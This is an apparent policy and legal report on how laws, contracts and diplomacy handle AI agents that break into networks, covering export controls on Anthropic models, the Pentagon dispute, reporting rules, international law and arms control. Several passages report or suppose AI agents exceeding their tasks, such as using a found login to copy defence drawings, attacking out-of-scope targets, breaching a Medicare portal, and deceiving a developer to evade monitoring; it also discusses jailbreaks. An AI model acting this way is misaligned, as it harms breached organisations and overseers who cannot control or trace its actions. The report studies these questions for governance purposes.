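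"Voluntary" may also overstate how free the companies are, since the department that runs the tests can restrict exports. After the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. "Approve" describes a licensing system, but no US statute requires federal approval before a company releases an AI model.

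The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, including by simulating attacks on them, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a defence ministry's own hacking agent.

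China also has binding rules. Since 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. However, the published testing standards mainly cover what a model writes, such as politically forbidden text, and include much less on whether it can break into a network. The 2023 rules also do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. China may secretly test models for hacking ability, but there is little public documentation either way.

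### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In early June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5, for selected organisations, and Fable 5, which put similar abilities behind safeguards so that the public could use them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for foreigners. Any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need an export licence to use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) noted that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

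Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. An AI company normally knows a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship. People who wilfully break US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The government reversed the order in steps. In late June it let about 100 US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to vetted US organisations. In exchange, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models.

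#### Was the order justified?

The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon and other companies had warned the department that the models were vulnerable to them. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. If a jailbreak did give hackers the full abilities of Mythos, it made sense to cut off access before investigating, because nobody can take back an exploit once a model has written it.

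Anthropic said the order rested on a misunderstanding. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that the company's review had found only a limited number of relatively minor flaws, none of which could defeat the safeguards alone. The security experts who wrote to the government added that other models could do much the same work. A directive in late June did also tell OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, though, and OpenAI later released that model to the public.

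Restricting access by nationality was the weakest part of the order. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, and foreign hackers can use stolen keys or false accounts. The order also took away a tool that defenders in allied countries, and for a time American defenders, could use to find flaws in their own networks. It was therefore defensible as an emergency measure, but it was a poor way to control who could use the models. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. The accounts of the letter mention no level of risk at which the department would act again, so other developers don't know what would prompt it to do so.

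### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The Commerce Department feared that the wrong people could do too much with Anthropic's models, while the Pentagon complained that the company's restrictions limited the armed forces' use of them too much. Anthropic had refused to drop those restrictions because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. The government generally reserves that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and had reportedly never before applied it publicly to an American company.

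The supply chain risk label on Anthropic binds the Department of Defense and its contractors. The department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for it. A contractor that ignored the ban would risk losing its contracts. Other federal agencies may still use Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

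Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and it won one and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, finding that it had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case but held that the designation did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. It was enough that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

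Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is serious because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could in principle reach any of them. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Lin's decision remains in effect, but so does the ban on using Claude in defence work.

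The court's concern about "supply chain risk" was that Claude might refuse to work. None of this litigation is about a break-in to Pentagon systems, but the dispute does affect network security because it reportedly led to the NSA losing access to Mythos.

### Who has to report an intrusion?

Reporting laws determine whether a government learns of an incident, and they differ in who must report. A hypothetical case shows how they work.

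In February 2027 a Californian company asks an unreleased agent it is testing to collect figures on radar failures. The agent finds a login left on a public website, uses it to enter the system of a small US defence contractor, and copies 40 controlled but unclassified drawings of a radar part. Nobody is hurt, and the company notices only ten days later.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does the break-in count? | Penalty |
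|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clause in US defence contracts | The contractor, to the Department of Defense | 72 hours after discovery | Yes | Contract sanctions; damages if the contractor made false claims to the government |
| California's SB 53 | The AI developer, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not | Up to $1 million per violation for developers with revenue above $500 million |
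| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developers, to the state | 72 hours | Probably not | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Unclear | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the contractor has a clear duty. Its contract gives it 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects a system holding controlled defence information, whoever or whatever caused it. It must also preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, which would help investigators work out what the agent had done. But the 72 hours start when the contractor discovers the incident, and a small firm might never notice a single login with valid credentials.

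Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of forty drawings falls far short of that threshold. Even the Hugging Face attack would not have met the loss-of-control test, because it injured nobody. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, so its shorter deadline makes no difference here.

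The EU's rules are harder to apply. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. Copying drawings may not fit any of these categories. A voluntary code of practice for developers goes further, calling for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. However, the Act generally does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, and this agent was unreleased, so the company could argue that it had no duty to report to the EU.

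Ordinary hacking law also fits this case poorly, because the main US statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at the company intended to access this one.

None of the four rules requires the developer to tell the contractor. This is the most important gap, because the only clear duty depends on the contractor finding out. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government. If the developer in this example took as long, and the contractor then used its full three days, the Pentagon would learn of the theft 87 days after it happened without anyone having missed a deadline.

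#### Would new laws close the gap?

Two proposals in Congress would widen reporting. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would set up a programme to track incidents and vulnerabilities in AI that the Department of Defense develops, tests, buys or uses, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme might not cover an outside company's research agent. A separate bill, introduced in the Senate but not enacted, comes closer to covering one. Its text, published by GovInfo, lists "unauthorized autonomous action" and greater ability at cyber offence among the worrying model behaviours it covers, and would apparently require suppliers to report them to the Pentagon.

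Since November 2025, China has set a much shorter deadline, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour. That duty also falls on the owner of the breached network, so it too does little about an intrusion that only the AI company knows about.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The companies promised internal controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, a team to check those controls, and an outside auditor to check the team. Trump called this "self-policing" and the commitments "morally binding".

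The companies have since agreed to deadlines. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by the same date.

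These promises address the right problem, and missing a date would embarrass a company, but it would face no legal penalty under the Accord. Each company also chooses its own auditor. DeepSeek, whose open-weight models were the most common in the attackers' copies of ARTEX, has not signed.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October and put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

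Clayton has gone further in public. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said of AI agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". He also said that, after Anthropic's agent left incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, officials told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. The instruction achieved roughly what a duty to notify victims would, but it worked because the government already knew about the incident.

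The task force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's findings are due after 120 days, which means 1 February 2027 counting from Trump's announcement, or about 12 February counting from the charter. Democratic critics, including Representative Lori Trahan, object that a task force is no substitute for safeguards backed by Congress. They are probably right about reporting, because the task force can only make recommendations, and a general duty to report, with penalties, would almost certainly need legislation.

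### Who may order a cyber operation?

A military that sends an AI agent into a foreign network needs the same permission as one that sends a human hacker. In the United States, offensive cyber operations ultimately depend on the president's authority. A 2018 presidential memorandum, most of which is secret, made it easier for the president to delegate approval to the defence secretary, so commanders no longer need a separate White House decision for every operation. Federal law requires the defence department to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations.

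In the UK, the Ministry of Defence and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ jointly run the National Cyber Force, which carries out such operations under ministers' authority. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets the foreign secretary authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes under British law. Some hacking also needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and a senior judge normally has to approve the warrant as well.

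Neither system was designed around AI agents, but neither appears to forbid them. A commander with approval to enter a particular network could presumably use an agent to do it. However, approval usually depends on an assessment of the target and the likely side effects, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned scope in AISI's simulation. If a military agent did the same, the people who launched it would have exceeded their authority without intending to. If they failed to notice, they could not tell Congress about it within 48 hours.

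### Do the rules on autonomous weapons cover cyber agents?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The directive, last updated in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review certain weapons before the department develops or fields them. An agent that selected which computers to disable would therefore not need that review, though a drone that selected its own targets might.

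The case for the exclusion is reasonable for most cyber operations, which injure nobody and have their own approval process, but weaker for an agent that could black out a hospital or spread beyond its target. If the directive did cover cyber agents, staff who ignored it might face discipline, but the department could still grant waivers or rewrite the directive because it is the department's own policy.

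The directive looks likely to be rewritten. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told a Senate hearing in May that it "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he gave mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space as examples. His examples did not include cyber agents.

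The US defence act for fiscal year 2026, the latest in force, increases Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons and gives it more insight into the defence department's legal reasoning, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Law & AI's list of the act's provisions also includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, security requirements for the AI systems the department buys, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The act binds the department, but Congress has to enforce most of these provisions through hearings and budgets.

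The US defense bills for 2027 would both promote the military's use of AI and set limits on it. A contents list from the House Armed Services Committee includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems". The second heading could cover cyber agents if the drafters choose to include them. The Senate's version would create a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the Senate bill also contains a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Since few intrusions are lethal, Kelly's provision would probably not cover an agent that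 spied on a network or shut down a supply system.

A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its own version on 22 July. In mid-November lawmakers still had to agree on a common text and on how much to spend, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start with a new one.

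## What do international law and diplomacy say about AI intrusions?

No treaty deals specifically with AI agents that break into another country's networks. Governments have to apply older rules on sovereignty, force and state responsibility, which courts and diplomats developed with human officials in mind. Under those rules, a secret intrusion that only copies files may be lawful, and if a company's agent exceeds its task, there may be no state that is responsible. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident.

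### Is a secret intrusion into a military network unlawful?

Lawyers often begin with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual is not legally binding, and states' own declarations matter more because customary international law develops from what states do and accept as law. These declarations conflict on sovereignty.

France and the African Union take the strictest view. According to Lawfare, they hold that any unauthorised access by a foreign state violates sovereignty, whatever its effects. The African Union speaks for 55 states, which have mostly been targets of such operations. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a violation required an effect, such as physical damage, equipment that stops working, or interference with a government function such as national defence, but they could not agree about milder effects.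 The UK recognises no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace and instead considers whether the operation coerced another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself.

The Tallinn experts thought that international law does not prohibit peacetime spying as such, although a spy's method may be unlawful. Most states seem content with this. They spy on one another and punish foreign spies under their own criminal law. This complicates the strict view that all unauthorised access is unlawful, which would make nearly all cyber espionage unlawful because nobody can copy files from a network without getting in.

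The following invented cases show where the positions differ.

| What a state's agent does in a foreign military network | France and the African Union | Most Tallinn experts | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies maintenance records | Unlawful | Not unlawful in itself | Not unlawful in itself |
| Disables the servers that schedule repairs | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if it amounts to coercion |
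| Makes a missile explode and kill its crew | Unlawful use of force | Unlawful use of force | Unlawful use of force |

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force. Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. International Law Blog (2026) stresses that this depends on objective facts rather than motives. An AI agent that wrecked a radar while looking for a spending table could therefore have used force even though nobody intended the damage.

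France said in 2019 that penetrating its military systems to compromise its defences might be a use of force even without physical effects. That test depends on the intruder's purpose, which the victim of a hidden breach usually cannot establish.

The UN Charter allows self-defence only against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Experts who worked on the Tallinn Manual agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but not on whether it was an armed attack. Copying files falls well below the thresholds for both a use of force and an armed attack, so a government that bombed the source of such an intrusion would itself break international law.

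### Whose act is it?

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Commission's articles on attribution reflect customary law and apply to cyber operations. Once investigators have traced an intrusion, legal attribution determines whether it counts as a state's act.

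An AI agent is not a legal person, so the practical approach is to treat its actions as those of whoever runs it. Chen and colleagues caution that systems working with little human intervention can obscure the human agency that lawyers normally look for.

#### A state's own agent

Suppose a navy's cyber unit launches an agent to map a rival's port, with orders to change nothing, and the agent shuts down the cranes. The unit is an organ of the state, and a state is responsible for the actions of its organs even when they disobey instructions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment, without authorisation, to disable another country's power grid. The rule prevents states from escaping responsibility by claiming that their orders were disobeyed, and that reason applies equally to software.

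The example may soon become real. According to Just Security, the US promises in its cyber strategy to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". Another Just Security article warns that losing control of agents a government had sent against real targets could be much more dangerous than the Hugging Face attack.

#### A contractor's agent

If the navy hires a company to map the port, the state's responsibility for the company's acts depends on the relationship between the two. If a law gives the company governmental powers, the state is responsible for how the company uses them, even when it exceeds them. A company that depends completely on the state counts as part of it. An ordinary defence contractor has neither status, so the state is responsible only if the contractor acted on the state's instructions or under its "direction or control".

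Those words require more than money or influence. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua and had helped select their targets. It still did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

In the port example, an instruction to enter the network would probably make the entry the state's act. To hold the state responsible for the crane shutdown too, the victim would have to show that officials had ordered or controlled it, or that it was part of the assigned task. This would be hard to prove if the contract let the agent choose its own methods, which gives governments a reason to outsource their riskiest operations.

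The Accenture case does not raise this question, because the contractor was working for the same government whose network it allegedly exposed.

#### A private company's agent that exceeded its task

The agent in the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, a private company, and there is no public evidence that the US government requested the agent's research, knew about it or controlled it. OpenAI is based in the United States and lets government officials test its models, but neither fact comes close to establishing effective control. The United States could still become responsible by adopting the intrusion as its own, for example by defending it and using the files, but there are no reports that it has done so. Therefore, probably no state is responsible for the break-in.

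This restricts how the victim may respond. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state obey the law, but only if the targeted state has committed a wrongful act. Chen and colleagues add that publicly blaming a state is no substitute for showing that it is legally responsible.

The victim can still remove the agent from its own network, protest, and sue or prosecute the company where its laws allow. Disabling servers abroad is harder to justify. The victim can plead necessity to excuse breaking a rule if that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest. The danger from an agent about to disable air defences might meet that test, but the danger from one that had copied health statistics would not.

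### What must the agent's home state do?

Even a state that is not responsible for an intrusion may have to act against it. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This is the basis of "due diligence", a duty to make reasonable efforts to stop such acts. A state can meet the duty even if its efforts fail.

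UN members endorsed a similar norm for cyberspace in 2015, under which states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The norm is voluntary, but France, Germany and the Netherlands consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, as did the Tallinn experts. The UK and Israel have said there is too little state practice to establish a binding rule.

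Another difficulty is that the norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which the International Law Commission's rules define as acts of a state. Read literally, the norm would not cover a company's agent that was working for no state, although governments could choose to read it more broadly.

#### Australia's complaint

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August but told Australia only on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company "took way too long to inform the government", according to Hindustan Times' *First-ever known AI hack of govt system*. Due diligence, however, binds states rather than companies. The United States would have breached it only if American officials knew, or had good reason to know, about the intrusion and failed to take reasonable steps.

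Australia has a good complaint about how a company behaved, but a weak legal claim against the United States. Nothing published shows that US officials knew about the intrusion before September, and they could not have stopped it because it was over by the time OpenAI found it. The Tallinn experts also required serious harm, and access to aggregate statistics probably does not qualify.

A future claim might be stronger because the US government now knows that American companies' agents sometimes break into foreign systems, so it would find it harder to present another breach as unforeseeable. But most of the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks for harm that nobody had yet identified. A duty to notify foreign victims promptly would probably need a new law or agreement.

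Australia has set up a taskforce to examine whether its existing processes suit AI incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN in September that countries need fast, accurate reporting, according to CBC Barbados' *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Two days later he admitted that OpenAI had not been "as fast as we would have liked".

### The US–China incident channel

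At their Washington summit in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed that their governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI incident channel and the military crisis communications would need to work together, because officials who find an AI agent in a command network may not know at first whether it is an accident or an attack.

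Experts differ on what should trigger a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

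The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A hidden foothold in a military network would also fail Chan's test if it had caused no damage. Chan's threshold would prevent a flood of minor reports, but it would exclude the kind of intrusion that a rival could most easily mistake for preparation for war.

Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general requirement, so its government might have nothing to pass on.

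China might also doubt a prompt American warning, and the United States is just as likely to doubt a Chinese one. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The agents' instructions and records might be the most convincing evidence, but sharing them could expose a company's secrets or a military's methods.

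#### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said more generally that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

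The scope is uncertain because Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", and a quiet intrusion might not count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained publicly how it would monitor compliance.

China's official summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. None of these accounts describes a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

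### The United Nations

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). RTTNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents.

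Governments disagreed about how much to regulate AI internationally. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and France wanted an international framework. The United States opposed a global regulator. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Since the United States can veto Security Council resolutions, the Council is unlikely to impose binding rules while Trump holds that position.

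The UN's cyber security talks have produced more practical results. Besides the 2015 norms, they led to a directory, launched in 2024, that helps governments contact one another's cyber officials during an incident. In 2025 members agreed to make the talks permanent. An AI company cannot use the directory, but its government could use it to warn a foreign victim.

The talks mainly concern the behaviour of states. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that the talks have not addressed defensive systems that act on their own, for example by blocking or rerouting traffic in ways that affect another country. The European think tank interface argues that the UN norms often lack clarity, practical guidance and enforcement.

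UN discussions of military AI leave a similar gap. An expert group on lethal autonomous weapons was due to report to a treaty review conference in November 2026, but an agent that only copies files is not a lethal weapon. In 2024 the General Assembly began a wider discussion of AI in the armed forces, which could include military cyber agents but probably not a company's research agent that entered a defence network by accident.

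### Why are limits on cyber agents harder to verify than limits on missiles?

Missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites could watch many of the sites.

An AI agent is software, which its owner can copy. A state that declared ten agents could run a thousand the next day, and inspectors who deleted all thousand could not know whether another copy existed. Inspectors could also learn little about the agents' purpose from the computers, because defenders and ordinary businesses can use the same machines and models. Running a few agents would not require a conspicuous facility or much money.

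Inspecting a military agent could also make it useless as a weapon. If inspectors learned which flaws it exploited, their government could fix those flaws in its own networks, whereas counting a missile does not stop it from working. States would therefore resist the detailed inspections that a useful agreement might need.

A promise to keep humans involved would be difficult to check even with access to records. GTG-1002's operators sometimes approved an attack in two minutes. An agreement would have to specify whether such a short review counts as human involvement, and a state could still fabricate the record of approval afterwards.

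States could more easily count the largest data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But limiting them would also restrict civilian AI and would not remove models that already exist.

States could also promise to keep AI agents out of particular networks, such as nuclear command and control. Each state could then look for violations on its own systems without inspecting its rival's. This would work only if defenders could find the intruders and identify who sent them. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* warns that AI tools that can rewrite their own code may make intrusions harder for victim states to detect. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
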